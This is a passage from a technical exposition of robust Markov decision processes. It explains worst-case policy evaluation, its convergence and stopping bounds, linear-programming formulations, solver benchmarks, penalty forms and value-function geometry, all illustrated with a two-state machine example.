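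$$(Tv)(s) = r(s) + \gamma\, w_s(v), \qquad w_s(v) = \min_{P_s \in \mathcal{U}_s} \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'} P_s(s'\mid a)\,v(s').$$

Here $P_s$ is the model's row for state $s$. If rewards depend on the next state, the evaluator adds them to $\gamma v(s')$ inside the minimum, so the adversary accounts for both.

This update has the same form as in an ordinary Markov decision process because, once the policy is fixed, only the adversary has choices left. Ho and colleagues write these choices as a Markov decision process with the same states. An action in state $s$ is a row from $\mathcal{U}_s$, the next state follows that row averaged over the policy's actions, and the reward is $-r(s)$. They prove that the optimal value of this process is minus the robust value of the policy. Grand-Clément drops the minus sign and has the adversary minimise the value instead.

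The construction relies on s-rectangularity, because in a Markov decision process the actions available in one state cannot depend on choices made in another. Unlike the textbook case, there are infinitely many actions per state, but if each $\mathcal{U}_s$ is closed, some row still attains the minimum because the expectation is continuous in the row. If $\mathcal{U}_s$ is a polytope, some corner attains the minimum because the expectation is linear in the row, so the adversary needs to consider only the corners. The sets need not be convex, because adding all mixtures of allowed rows does not change the minimum of a linear function.

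### Why the recursion has one answer

Write $\lVert x \rVert$ for the largest absolute entry of a vector. The operator $T$ brings any two value vectors $u$ and $v$ closer together by at least the factor $\gamma$. To see this, fix a state $s$ and let $p$ be the row (averaged over the policy's actions) that is worst for $v$. The adversary could also use $p$ against $u$, so

$$w_s(u) \;\le\; p\cdot u \;\le\; p\cdot v + \lVert u-v\rVert \;=\; w_s(v) + \lVert u-v\rVert.$$

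The second inequality holds because $p$ is a probability distribution, and an average of differences is at most the largest difference. Exchanging $u$ and $v$ gives the reverse inequality. Multiplying by $\gamma$ yields

$$\lVert Tu - Tv\rVert \le \gamma\,\lVert u - v\rVert.$$

A map with this property is a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, a vector $\hat v$ with $\hat v = T\hat v$, and applying $T$ repeatedly to any starting vector gives a sequence that converges to $\hat v$.

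It remains to check that $\hat v$ is the robust value, the lowest return under a single model that never changes. The rows that attain the minimum at $\hat v$, one for each state, form a model $\hat P$. This model belongs to the uncertainty set because the set is s-rectangular, and no other step of the argument uses that property. Since $\hat v = r + \gamma \hat P\hat v$, $\hat v$ is the ordinary value of the policy under $\hat P$.

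For any other model $P$ in the set, each row of $P$ gives an expected next-state value under $\hat v$ at least as large as the minimising row does, so $\hat v \le r + \gamma P\hat v$. As in the previous section's comparison argument, subtracting $v_P = r + \gamma P v_P$ and repeating the inequality gives $\hat v \le v_P$ in every state. The model $\hat P$ is therefore worst for every starting state, and the robust return from a random start is $\mu^\top \hat v$.

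The iterate $T^t 0$ is the lowest expected reward over $t$ steps that an adversary can force when it may choose a new row at every step. These iterates converge to $\hat v$, so in the long run this adversary does no better than one that must keep the same rows. Iyengar's equivalence of the static and dynamic adversaries therefore extends to s-rectangular sets when the policy is stationary.

### Running it on the machine

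Let the breakdown probability $p$ range over $[0.1, 0.3]$ and the repair probability $q$ over $[0.2, 0.6]$, each free of the other. The update is

$$v(G) \leftarrow 1 + 0.9\min_{p}\big[(1-p)\,v(G) + p\,v(B)\big], \qquad v(B) \leftarrow 0.9\min_q\big[q\,v(G) + (1-q)\,v(B)\big].$$

The minimum is at $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.2$ whenever the working state is worth more than the broken one. Starting from $(0,0)$, the first three iterates are $(1, 0)$, $(1.63, 0.18)$ and $(2.08, 0.42)$. The iterates approach $(5.09, 3.27)$, compared with nominal values of $(7.19, 5.63)$.

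When should the iteration stop? The contraction property supplies a test that uses only the latest change. The distance from $v$ to $\hat v$ is at most the distance from $v$ to $Tv$ plus the distance from $Tv$ to $T\hat v = \hat v$, and the latter is at most $\gamma\lVert \hat v - v\rVert$. Rearranging gives

$$\lVert \hat v - v\rVert \;\le\; \frac{\lVert Tv - v\rVert}{1-\gamma}.$$

The numerator is the residual. In the machine example, the fourth iterate is $(2.42, 0.68)$, so the third iterate has a residual of 0.35 and an error of at most 3.5. Its true error is 3.0.

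When the discount factor is close to 1, a small residual can still leave a large error in the value. Ho and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.995$ in their experiments and accept a residual of 0.1 on an inventory problem, which allows an error of 20. Cutting the error a thousandfold also takes more rounds, about 66 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and almost 1,400 at $\gamma = 0.995$.

The evaluator can get much tighter bounds from the same numbers. If every entry of $u$ is at least as large as the matching entry of $v$, the same is true of $Tu$ and $Tv$, and adding a constant $c$ to all entries of $v$ adds $\gamma c$ to all entries of $Tv$. Those two facts imply

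$$Tv + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\min_s\,(Tv - v)(s) \;\le\; \hat v \;\le\; Tv + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\max_s\,(Tv-v)(s),$$

where the correction applies to every state alike. After four updates of the machine, the smallest change is 0.255 and the largest is 0.346, so $\hat v(G)$ lies between 4.72 and 5.54. After ten updates the two bounds are less than 0.01 apart, while the residual test would take 58 updates to guarantee that accuracy. The gain is this large because both states' values grow at nearly the same rate after a few rounds, and the bounds depend only on the difference.

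Reporting the lower bound preserves the statistical guarantee. An unfinished iterate can lie above $\hat v$, so it may exceed the policy's true value even when the uncertainty set contains the true model. If every state starts at $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, no update lowers any value, so every iterate is a lower bound on $\hat v$.

### Policy iteration for the adversary

Value iteration improves the numbers a little in every round. The adversary's process also allows policy iteration, which improves the model instead:

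1. Choose any model in the set, such as the nominal one, and solve the linear system for its value $v_P$.
2. In each state, solve the one-state problem with next-state values $v_P$, and replace the current row if the new one gives a lower expectation.
3. If no row changed, stop. Otherwise solve the linear system for the new model and return to step 2.

The value never rises in any state, because the new model $P'$ satisfies $r + \gamma P' v_P \le v_P$, and the comparison argument above then gives $v_{P'} \le v_P$. If the uncertainty sets are polytopes and the adversary always picks corners, it has finitely many models to choose from and never returns to one it has left, so the procedure stops at the exact answer. On curved sets such as KL balls, the procedure converges but may never stop on its own, so the residual test determines when to end it.

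In the machine example, the value under the nominal model is $(7.19, 5.63)$. The working state has the higher value, so step 2 switches to $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.2$. Solving the linear system for that model gives $(5.09, 3.27)$. No further switch lowers the value, so the method finishes after two linear solves instead of dozens of iterations.

Solving a dense linear system with $n$ states takes on the order of $n^3$ operations and requires storing an $n \times n$ matrix, so larger problems need a less direct method. Ho and colleagues solve the systems directly for inventory problems with up to about 1,000 states. They use modified policy iteration for a cart-pole problem (balancing a pole on a moving cart) with up to 20,000 states. This method holds the adversary's rows fixed for several ordinary updates, each taking one matrix-vector product, before solving the one-state problems again.

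### Checking the answer

Whichever method the evaluator uses, the result should include both the values and the rows that attained the last minima. These rows form a complete model, which the evaluator can test in three steps.

The evaluator first checks that the model belongs to the uncertainty set, meaning that every row consists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1 and lies within the stated radius. The closed formula for L2 balls fails this check when the radius is too large, because it returns negative probabilities. Next, the evaluator solves the ordinary linear system at this model. The solution is the exact value of the policy under one allowed model, so it is an upper bound on the robust value and can be paired with a lower bound from the iteration. Finally, the evaluator applies $T$ once more to that solution to see whether the adversary can still do better. If nothing changes,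 the solution equals the robust value.

Iteration often identifies the worst-case model before it gets close to that model's value. In the machine example, the check succeeds after a single update. The iterate is then $(1, 0)$, far from the true value, but the minimising rows are already $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.2$. Solving the system at this model gives $(5.09, 3.27)$, and applying $T$ leaves it unchanged.

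The check also catches a common programming error, a reversed sign in a problem stated in costs. If the code maximises where it should minimise, it returns the best case, $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.6$, with a value of 8.77 from G, above the nominal 7.19. If the set contains the nominal model, a robust value above the nominal one is always wrong.

### Exact evaluation in polynomial time

Value iteration takes more rounds as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and the number of corners that policy iteration may have to visit can grow exponentially with the number of next states. Suilen and Pérez, in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, show that exact evaluation is still possible in polynomial time when the discount factor is part of the input, for deterministic policies and (s,a)-rectangular sets made of polytopes. They do this by writing the whole evaluation as one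 linear program.

The starting point is that $\hat v$ is the largest vector satisfying

$$v(s) \le r(s) + \gamma\, p\cdot v \qquad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every allowed row } p.$$

Any such $v$ satisfies $v \le Tv$, and repeated updates raise it to $\hat v$. So the evaluator can find $\hat v$ by maximising the sum of the entries of $v$ under these constraints. For the machine, only the extreme values of $p$ and $q$ are needed, which gives four inequalities, two for $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.3$ and two for $q = 0.2$ and $q = 0.6$. At the solution $(5.09, 3.27)$, the inequalities for $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.2$ hold with equality.

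In general the constraints are too many to list. An interval set is easy to describe by two limits per next state, yet it can have exponentially many corners. Suilen and Pérez therefore replace the list by a certificate. Describe the allowed rows in state $s$ by inequalities, $D_s p \le b_s$, which include the conditions that the entries are non-negative and sum to 1. By linear programming duality, the constraint holds for every allowed row exactly when there is a vector $y_s \ge 0$ with

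$$D_s^\top y_s = -\gamma v, \qquad v(s) + b_s\cdot y_s \le r(s).$$

If such a $y_s$ exists, then for any allowed $p$ we have $\gamma\,p\cdot v = -y_s\cdot D_s p \ge -y_s\cdot b_s \ge v(s) - r(s)$, which is the original constraint. The converse follows from the strong duality theorem.

The new conditions are linear in $v$ and $y_s$ together. With $n$ states and at most $m$ inequalities per polytope, the program has at most $(m+1)n$ variables and $(2m+1)n$ constraints. Standard algorithms solve it in time polynomial in its size and in the number of digits of its entries, which include $\gamma$. Earlier work had established the result for Markov chains with interval probabilities, and the proof by Suilen and Pérez also covers that case.

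The common polyhedral uncertainty sets fit this form. An L1 ball can be described by the inequalities $p_i - \bar p_i \le l_i$, $\bar p_i - p_i \le l_i$ and $\sum_i l_i \le \psi$, where $l_i$ is an auxiliary variable that bounds the error in $p_i$. Without these variables, it would need exponentially many inequalities, one for each pattern of signs. Suilen and Pérez give polynomial-size translations of this kind for interval, L1 and L∞ sets.

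The certificate argument also holds for randomised policies. With an s-rectangular polytope, the adversary minimises $\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,p_a\cdot v$, which is still linear in the rows, and the policy's probabilities enter the program as constants. Evaluation therefore still takes polynomial time. Finding the best policy is harder because the probabilities are then unknowns that multiply $v$.

The result does not cover curved sets. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) point out in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* that the worst-case values for these sets can be irrational even when all the inputs are fractions. A computer can therefore only approximate them. For KL and L2 balls, iteration with a stopping test is the natural method.

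### One large program or many small ones

The large linear program has a polynomial bound, but it isn't necessarily the fastest choice in practice. Suilen and Pérez compared two ways of finding the best policy on problems derived from Frozen Lake, a small grid game in which a player crosses ice with holes in it. Robust bounded value iteration solves many small programs per round and keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value. Robust policy iteration evaluates each candidate policy with the single large program.

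On a problem with 625 states, value iteration took 333 seconds and 143 rounds, while policy iteration took 15 seconds and six or seven rounds. With 10,000 states, value iteration took 5,298 seconds and policy iteration took 392. At 160,000 states, value iteration reached its two-hour limit, and policy iteration ran out of memory during the first evaluation on a computer with 32 gigabytes. Solving one large program keeps the number of rounds low but requires more memory, so an iterative method with a fast one-state solver is the safer choice for big sparse models.

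Specialised one-state solvers make the iterative methods much faster. In the 2021 experiments, Ho and colleagues timed 200 rounds of updates on an inventory problem with 500 states and many possible order sizes. With a separate L1 set for each state-action pair, Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, took 583 seconds and their algorithm took 0.36. With one shared budget per state, the times were 1,716 and 20 seconds. On the cart-pole problem, which has two actions and few possible next states, their algorithm was only about ten times faster because each linear program was already small.

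These timings are for a slightly different update, in which the decision-maker also chooses the best action probabilities in each state. With separate sets, evaluating a fixed deterministic policy takes less computation, since each state needs a single solution instead of one per action. With a shared budget, the two problems differ in structure. If the decision-maker can choose the probabilities, the adversary has to lower every action's value, because the decision-maker would otherwise pick an action whose value was left high. In the earlier example with two identical actions and a budget of 0.4, the adversary must use 0.2 on each, and the result is 6.4, compared with 5.92 for the fixed probabilities 0.8 and 0.2.

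The 2026 algorithms of Ho and colleagues use this structure. They guess a target value, compute for each action the smallest deviation from the nominal distribution that brings its expectation down to the target, and add up the deviations. If the total exceeds the budget, the target is too low, and bisection adjusts it. For the swapped KL divergence, the smallest deviation that reaches a target $\beta$ is

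$$\max_{\alpha\ge 0}\ \Big[-\beta\alpha - \log\sum_i \bar p_i\,e^{-\alpha z_i}\Big].$$

In the running example, a target of 6.19 requires a divergence of 0.05, which matches the earlier calculation read in the opposite direction.

With $S$ states and $A$ actions, an ordinary round of updates takes on the order of $AS^2$ operations. Up to factors for the desired precision, the new algorithms multiply this by $\log S$ for weighted L1 sets, by $\log A$ for both KL versions and by $S$ for weighted L2 sets. The best earlier method for weighted L1 sets with a shared budget took on the order of $AS^3\log S$ operations. Ho and colleagues tested the algorithms on random problems with 10 to 100 states, using one processor thread, against the commercial solvers CPLEX, Gurobi and MOSEK. For the KL sets they compared against only MOSEK, because the other two can't handle the logarithms directly.

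| Set | Speed-up for one action's deviation | Speed-up for the full update in one state |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 240 to 1,500 times | 10 to 430 times |
| L2 | 40 to 1,200 times | 4 to 260 times |
| KL with swapped roles | 100 to 200 times | 30 to 300 times |
| KL as defined above ("Burg entropy" in the paper) | 570 to 730 times | 70 to 600 times |

The speed-ups for the full update are mostly smaller, because the commercial solvers were run on a simplified formulation that already exploits part of its structure. On the largest L1 problems, the new method was also up to 30 times faster than an earlier algorithm by the same authors. The bisection on a target does not apply to a fixed policy with a shared budget, where the adversary lowers a weighted average and may leave some actions untouched. The 2021 pricing method is still the one to use in that case.

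Fast updates matter most when evaluation is one step in a search for a good policy. Exact values are rarely necessary early in the search, so partial policy iteration, the title method of the 2021 paper, evaluates each candidate by solving the adversary's process only until the residual falls below $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon_k$, where $\varepsilon_k$ is the error allowed in round $k$. If the allowed errors shrink faster than $\gamma^k$, the policies converge to the best one at least as fast as value iteration guarantees, for both kinds of rectangular set.

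On the inventory problem with 1,000 states and weighted L1 sets for each state-action pair, partial policy iteration took 6.9 seconds and robust value iteration took 394. Robust modified policy iteration, an older method that runs a fixed number of value-iteration steps per evaluation, took 14.4 seconds. With unweighted sets, the older method was faster than partial policy iteration, at 0.23 seconds against 0.59, because the updates were so fast that solving linear systems no longer saved time. With a shared weighted budget, where the older method does not apply, partial policy iteration took 163 seconds and value iteration took 519.

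## What robust value functions look like

Robust evaluation returns a vector of values and a worst-case model. For rectangular uncertainty sets, their structure shows which models the adversary needs to consider, which states cause the loss in value, and how the robust value changes with the policy.

### Changing one row of the model

Cramer's rule, which solves a linear system with determinants, gives each entry of $v_P = (I-\gamma P)^{-1}r$ as a ratio of two polynomials in the entries of $P$. Both polynomials have degree one in the entries of any single row, so if only one row changes, each entry of $v_P$ is a ratio of two linear functions of that row.

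The Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates an inverse matrix after a change of this kind, gives the ratio explicitly. Let $c(t)$ be the expected discounted number of visits to state $s$ from a start in $t$ under $P$. Replacing the row $p$ of state $s$ by $p'$ gives

$$v_{P'} \;=\; v_P + \gamma\,\frac{(p'-p)\cdot v_P}{c(s)-\gamma\,p'\cdot c}\;c.$$

The denominator is positive because $c(s)$ is the largest entry of $c$, since a trajectory that starts elsewhere must reach $s$ before it accumulates any visits there. A new row always changes the value vector by a multiple of $c$, so the value vector moves along a straight line as the row varies. Because the entries of $c$ are never negative, a new row cannot raise one state's value and lower another's.

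The value function doesn't change at a constant rate as a transition probability varies. In the machine example with the repair probability at $q = 0.4$, raising the breakdown probability $p$ from 0.1 to 0.3 moves the values of the working and broken states from $(8.36, 6.55)$ to $(6.30, 4.93)$. At $p = 0.2$, halfway through that increase, the values have already moved 57% of the distance.

### Why extreme points are enough

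The adversary needs only the corners of a polytope, as the previous section noted, and only the extreme points of a curved set, meaning points that are not mixtures of two others. When one row varies along a segment and the others stay fixed, the value is a ratio of linear functions with a positive denominator. This ratio only rises, only falls or stays constant, so its minimum is at an end of the segment. With an s-rectangular set, the adversary can therefore replace mixed rows one state at a time, without raising the value, until every row is an extreme point.

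The replacement works only if one row can change without changing the others. Suppose a coupled set uses the same number $\xi$ in two states. The system moves on from the first state with probability $\xi$ and from the second with probability $1-\xi$, and it incurs a large loss only if it does both. The chance of this is $\xi(1-\xi)$, which is highest at $\xi = 0.5$, so the worst model is in the middle of the set.

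How much this result narrows the adversary's choices depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. An L1 ball over $k$ next states has $k(k-1)$ corners if it stays inside the set of probability distributions, one for each ordered pair of next states between which the adversary can move probability. With 20 next states, that is 380 corners. An L∞ ball over 20 next states has 184,756, one for each way of raising half the probabilities and lowering the other half. Every point on the curved boundary of an L2 or KL ball is extreme, so the adversary still has infinitely many choices.

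*The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (Wang, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proves that the same reduction works for all stationary policies at once. An evaluator comparing many policies can therefore discard everything except the extreme points of the uncertainty set's convex hull before starting, without changing any robust value.

Which extreme point is worst still depends on the policy. Grand-Clément gives an example with one uncertain state, two actions and $\gamma = 0.5$. The system leaves the state with probability $p$ under one action and $1-p$ under the other, and leaving is worth 1 and 2 respectively. If the policy takes the first action with probability $x$, the value is

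$$v \;=\; \frac{2\,\big(xp + 2(1-x)(1-p)\big)}{1+xp+(1-x)(1-p)}.$$

The value is a ratio of linear functions of $p$, so it is monotone in $p$, and its minimum over $0 \le p \le 1$ occurs at $p=0$ or $p=1$. The value is $4(1-x)/(2-x)$ at $p=0$ and $2x/(1+x)$ at $p=1$. For $x=0.5$ the worst case is $p=1$, with a value of 0.67. For $x=0.9$ it is $p=0$, with a value of 0.36. The two endpoint values are equal at $x=\sqrt3-1\approx0.73$. The value is then 0.85 for every $p$, so every model in the set is a worst-case model.

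### Several worst models with different value vectors

Unlike in that example, tied models can give different values. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the policy always moves from the start state to a state that pays 0.5 per step for ever. A state the policy never visits leads to a state that pays 1 per step or one that pays −1, with probabilities that depend on an unknown $p'$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return from the start state is 4.5 whatever $p'$ is, so every model is a worst case for the start state. But the value of the unvisited state is $4.5\,(1-2p')$, which ranges from −4.5 to 4.5.

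The robust Bellman operator minimises in every state, including those the policy never reaches, so its fixed point $\hat v$ contains the −4.5. As shown in the previous section, a single model attains $\hat v$ for all starting states. Grand-Clément therefore describes $\hat v$ as the smallest worst-case value function, since no other is lower in any state.

The value vector of a worst-case model can differ from $\hat v$ only in states that the system never visits under that model. Suppose $P$ is a worst-case model for the start distribution $\mu$. Then $v_P \ge \hat v$ everywhere and $\mu^\top v_P = \mu^\top \hat v$, so the two agree in every possible start state. If they agree in some state, they also agree in every next state that $P$ can reach from it, because if $v_P$ were higher than $\hat v$ in one of those next states, it would also be higher in the original state. By induction, they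 agree in every state that the system can visit under $P$.

Two correct programs can compute the same return but different value vectors. If the start distribution gives every state positive probability, the value vector is unique, although several models may still attain it.

### The loss, state by state

Let $\bar P$ be the nominal model, $\bar v$ the policy's value under it, and $\bar d$ its occupancy measure. In each state, let $\ell(s)$ be the amount by which the adversary lowers the expected next-state value, measured with the robust values:

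$$\ell(s) = \bar P_s\cdot\hat v - w_s(\hat v).$$

Here $\bar P_s$ is the nominal row of state $s$, averaged over the policy's actions. The robust recursion becomes $\hat v = r + \gamma \bar P\hat v - \gamma\ell$. This is an ordinary evaluation equation with a reduced reward, so

$$\mu^\top\hat v \;=\; \mu^\top\bar v \;-\; \gamma\sum_s \bar d(s)\,\ell(s).$$

The identity holds for every s-rectangular set. Each state contributes the damage the adversary does there, multiplied by the number of visits to that state under the nominal model. The factor $\gamma$ appears because changing the next state affects rewards only from the following step on.

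For L_p balls, $\ell(s)$ has a simple form. Let $b(s)$ be the radius in state $s$, averaged over the policy's actions. The adversary adds a vector $e$ to the nominal row. Its entries sum to zero and its L_p norm is at most $b(s)$. Because the entries sum to zero, subtracting a constant $\omega$ from all the values makes no difference, and Hölder's inequality gives

$$e\cdot v = e\cdot(v-\omega\mathbf 1) \;\ge\; -\,b(s)\,\lVert v-\omega\mathbf 1\rVert_*,$$

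where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the dual norm. The bound is tightest for the $\omega$ that makes the right-hand norm smallest. That smallest norm is the spread $\sigma(v)$, and some $e$ reaches the bound. So $\ell(s) = b(s)\,\sigma(\hat v)$, and

$$\mu^\top\hat v \;=\; \mu^\top\bar v \;-\; \gamma\,\sigma(\hat v)\sum_s \bar d(s)\,b(s).$$

| Ball | Spread $\sigma(v)$ | Spread of the values 10, 6, 2 |
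|---|---|---|
| L1 | Half the gap between the highest and lowest value | 4 |
| L2 | Square root of the summed squared deviations from the mean | 5.66 |
| L∞ | Sum of the absolute deviations from the median | 8 |

*Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) builds on this form, which researchers call regularisation because it turns an uncertain model into a known one with a penalty. The form also covers a single radius $\beta$ shared by all the actions in a state, where the effective radius is $\beta$ times the dual norm of the policy's action probabilities. For an L1 ball, that norm is the largest action probability. In the earlier example with a budget of 0.4 and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is $0.4 \times 0.8 \times 4 = 1.28$, which again gives 5.92.

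In the machine example, the ranges $p \in [0.1, 0.3]$ and $q \in [0.2, 0.6]$ are L1 balls of radius 0.2 and 0.4 around the nominal rows. The robust values $(5.09, 3.27)$ have a spread (half their difference) of 0.91. Starting from G, the nominal model gives 7.19 discounted visits to G and 2.81 to B, so the weighted radius is $7.19\times0.2 + 2.81\times0.4 = 2.56$. The penalty is $0.9 \times 0.91 \times 2.56 = 2.10$, which is exactly the gap between the nominal value of G, 7.19, and its robust value, 5.09. Kumar and colleagues (2025) print the penalty formula once without the $\gamma$, though a later lemma includes it. Omitting the $\gamma$ would give G a robust value of 4.86.

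### One unknown number

The formula contains the spread of the robust values, which the evaluator does not know in advance. In the machine example, using the nominal spread of 0.78 instead would give a penalty of 1.80, which is too small. But the spread is a single number, so the whole evaluation reduces to one equation.

Let $m = (I-\gamma\bar P)^{-1}b$ be the discounted total of the radii that the system meets from each start, and write $\kappa$ for the unknown spread. Then $\hat v = \bar v - \gamma\kappa m$, so $\kappa$ must satisfy

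$$\kappa = \sigma\big(\bar v - \gamma\kappa\,m\big).$$

The equation has only one solution, because any solution gives a fixed point of the robust Bellman operator, and that operator has only one fixed point. For the machine, $m = (2.56, 2.88)$ and the equation is $\kappa = \tfrac12(1.5625 + 0.28125\,\kappa)$, which gives $\kappa \approx 0.91$. Evaluation takes two linear solves under the nominal model and a search over one number.

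Iterative methods also get faster, because all states share the same spread and each round computes it only once. Kumar and colleagues timed updates of a policy-gradient method, each of which includes a robust evaluation, on random models with 500 states and 50 actions. With L1 balls, the penalty form took 1.3 times as long as the ordinary update. Solving the one-state problems as linear programs took 925 times as long for separate radii and 5,343 times as long for a shared one. But general linear programming is a weak baseline, since the sorting method of the previous section also solves the one-state problem for L1 balls in $k \log k$ time.

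### Why the worst model is a rank-one change

The adversary faces the same next-state values $\hat v$ in every state. Within an L_p ball, the best direction in which to push a row depends only on those values, so it is the same in every state. Only the size of the push differs. If $h$ is the direction, the worst model (averaged over the policy's actions) is

$$\hat P = \bar P - b\,h^\top.$$

The matrix $b\,h^\top$ has rank one, because all its rows are multiples of $h$. For an L1 ball, $h$ is $+\tfrac12$ at the most valuable state, $-\tfrac12$ at the least valuable one and 0 elsewhere. For an L2 ball, $h$ is the vector of deviations from the mean value, divided by the spread. In the machine example, $h = (\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, which changes the row of G from $(0.8, 0.2)$ to $(0.7, 0.3)$ and the row of B from $(0.4, 0.6)$ to $(0.2, 0.8)$. These are the worst probabilities found earlier.

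The worst occupancy measure $\hat d$ also follows from nominal quantities, by the Sherman–Morrison formula again:

$$\hat d^\top = \bar d^\top - \gamma\,\frac{\bar d\cdot b}{1+\gamma\,h\cdot m}\;h^\top(I-\gamma\bar P)^{-1}.$$

For the machine this gives 5.09 visits to G and 4.91 to B, instead of 7.19 and 2.81.

Visits under the nominal model determine each state's share of the total loss of 2.10, which is 1.18 for state G and 0.92 for state B. The gain from better data depends on visits under the worst-case model, where visits to B are far more frequent. A small reduction in the radius of state $s$ raises the robust return by $\gamma\,\sigma(\hat v)\,\hat d(s)$ per unit, where $\hat d(s)$ is the worst-case occupancy. Halving the radius for breakdowns raises the robust value from 5.09 to 5.54, while halving the radius for repairs raises it to 5.78. An evaluator deciding where to collect more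 data should therefore use the worst-case occupancy.

This assumes that the balls stay inside the set of probability distributions. Kumar and colleagues drop the requirement that probabilities be non-negative, and acknowledge that doing so can admit absurd models and make the result too conservative. The problem is severe in a large process. The Mars rover in the earlier example can reach only a few positions in one step, so nearly all entries in its rows are zero. Subtracting probability of reaching the best state from every row would make that entry negative in most rows. If the evaluator restores the constraint, the adversary has to move probability among the next states reachable from each state, so the direction varies from state to state and the rank-one form is lost. Without the constraint, even the convergence proof for the iteration can fail, because it relies on rows being probability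 distributions.

The chi-square ball shows that not every convex set leads to a rank-one change, a question Kumar and colleagues leave open. This ball measures each deviation relative to the nominal probability, so the worst direction depends on the nominal row as well as on the values. Suppose the next states are worth 10, 6 and 2 and the radius is 0.1. In a state with nominal row $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, the adversary changes the probabilities by about $(-0.14, +0.04, +0.11)$. In a state with nominal row $(0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$, the changes are about $(-0.11, -0.04, +0.14)$. The middle next state gains probability in the first case and loses it in the second, so the two changes are not multiples of each other. The state-by-state identity for the loss still holds for this ball, with a separate spread in each state.

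### All policies under a known model

Each stationary policy has a value vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per state. As the policy varies, these points form a shape. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (Dadashi, Ali Taïga et al., 2019) describes that shape for a known model.

Policies that agree on a state share the linear equation for that state, so their value vectors lie on a common hyperplane (a line if there are two states, a plane if there are three). If they agree on all states but one, their value vectors lie on a line. Dadashi and colleagues show that these vectors fill a segment of that line, along which the values of all states rise or fall together, and that the policy at each end takes a single action in the remaining state. This result, which they call the line theorem, follows from the Sherman–Morrison formula in the same way as the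 one-row result above. Changing the policy in one state changes that state's reward as well as its transition row, but the value vector still moves only along $c$.

The value also changes nonlinearly as a policy shifts probability from one action to another. In one example, a state offers a choice between staying for no reward and leaving for a reward of 1. A policy that leaves with probability $x$ has the value $x/(1-\gamma(1-x))$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that leaves half the time has a value of 0.91, compared with 1 for a policy that always leaves.

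When the policy may vary in every state, the set of value vectors is a finite union of convex polytopes, and the union may be non-convex. The set can cross itself, and at a crossing two policies that disagree in every state have the same values. It lies inside the convex hull of the values of deterministic policies. Changing the policy one state at a time connects any value vector to any other by a path of at most as many straight segments as there are states.

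### Cones under an uncertain model

Wang and colleagues find the corresponding shape for s-rectangular sets, and the machine is small enough to draw it. Put the value of the working state G on the horizontal axis and the value of the broken state B on the vertical axis. Each breakdown probability $p$ gives a line, the set of points that satisfy the equation for G:

$$v(G) = 1 + 0.9\big((1-p)\,v(G) + p\,v(B)\big).$$

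All these lines pass through $(10, 10)$. If both states are worth 10, it doesn't matter where the machine goes next, and $10 = 1 + 0.9\times10$ holds for every $p$. Similarly, all the lines for B pass through $(0, 0)$, because B earns nothing. In general, the lines or hyperplanes for state $s$ all meet at the point where every state is worth $r(s)/(1-\gamma)$.

For a start in G, the adversary picks the line with the lowest $v(G)$ at each height, which is the leftmost one. Below $(10, 10)$ this is the line for $p = 0.3$. Above that point the broken state is worth more than the working one, so the adversary prefers to keep the machine working and picks $p = 0.1$. The leftmost boundary therefore bends at $(10, 10)$. For B, the lowest line is the one for $q = 0.2$ to the right of the origin and the one for $q = 0.6$ to the left, so the lower boundary bends at $(0, 0)$. The two bent lines cross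 only at $(5.09, 3.27)$, which is the robust value.

With more states, each bent line becomes a cone-shaped surface. Wang and colleagues prove that the robust values of all policies that act the same way in a given state lie on the same cone, and that a policy's robust value is the only point where its cones for all the states meet.

The penalty form describes the same cones. For L_p balls, the surface for state $s$ consists of the vectors with $v(s) = r(s) + \gamma\bar P_s\cdot v - \gamma\,b(s)\,\sigma(v)$. The penalty is zero at the tip, where all states have the same value, and grows in proportion to distance along any straight line from the tip. If $b(s) = 0$, the cone flattens into the hyperplane of the known model. With an L2 ball and at least three states, the cone is round. With a polytope such as an L1 ball, it consists of flat pieces, one for each corner of the polytope that is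 the worst case for some $v$.

### What happens to the line theorem

Suppose the operator of the machine can choose between two products in state G. One earns 1 per step and the other loses 1 per step, and both have the same ranges for $p$ and $q$ as before. The operator has no choice in state B, so all policies agree there.

Under the nominal model, the policies' values form a straight segment from $(7.19, 5.63)$ to $(-7.19, -5.63)$. The robust values start at $(5.09, 3.27)$ for the profitable product and run along the bent line for B to $(0, 0)$, the value of an even mixture. The path turns there because, once the working state loses money, the adversary keeps the machine in it with rare breakdowns and quick repairs. The path ends at $(-8.77, -7.40)$. A straight segment between the two ends would pass through $(0, -0.65)$ instead of the origin, so the line theorem is false for robust values,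 even with two states and interval sets.

For larger problems, Wang and colleagues explain that policies differing in only one state have robust values on the intersection of the other states' cones. Under a known model, the cones are replaced by hyperplanes, which intersect in a line with a known direction. The intersection of cones can be a curve, and Wang and colleagues know of no closed formula for it.

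Let $x$ be the robust value of the state $s$ where the policies differ. The robust value of every other state is a concave function of $x$ with a slope between 0 and $\gamma$. This is because, from any other state $t$, the system collects rewards until it first reaches $s$, where its remaining value is $x$. Under one model, the value of $t$ is therefore a constant plus a slope times $x$, and the slope is the expected value of $\gamma^\tau$, where $\tau$ is the time until the system reaches $s$. Each model gives one such line, and the adversary picks the lowest line at each $x$. A minimum of lines with non-negative slopes is concave and never decreases. In the machine, the slope for B is 0.84 when $x$ is negative and 0.64 when it is positive.

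The ordering in the line theorem still holds for robust values. If two policies differ in only one state, one of them has robust values at least as high as the other's in every state. However, the robust value functions of policies that differ only in that state need not lie on a straight line.

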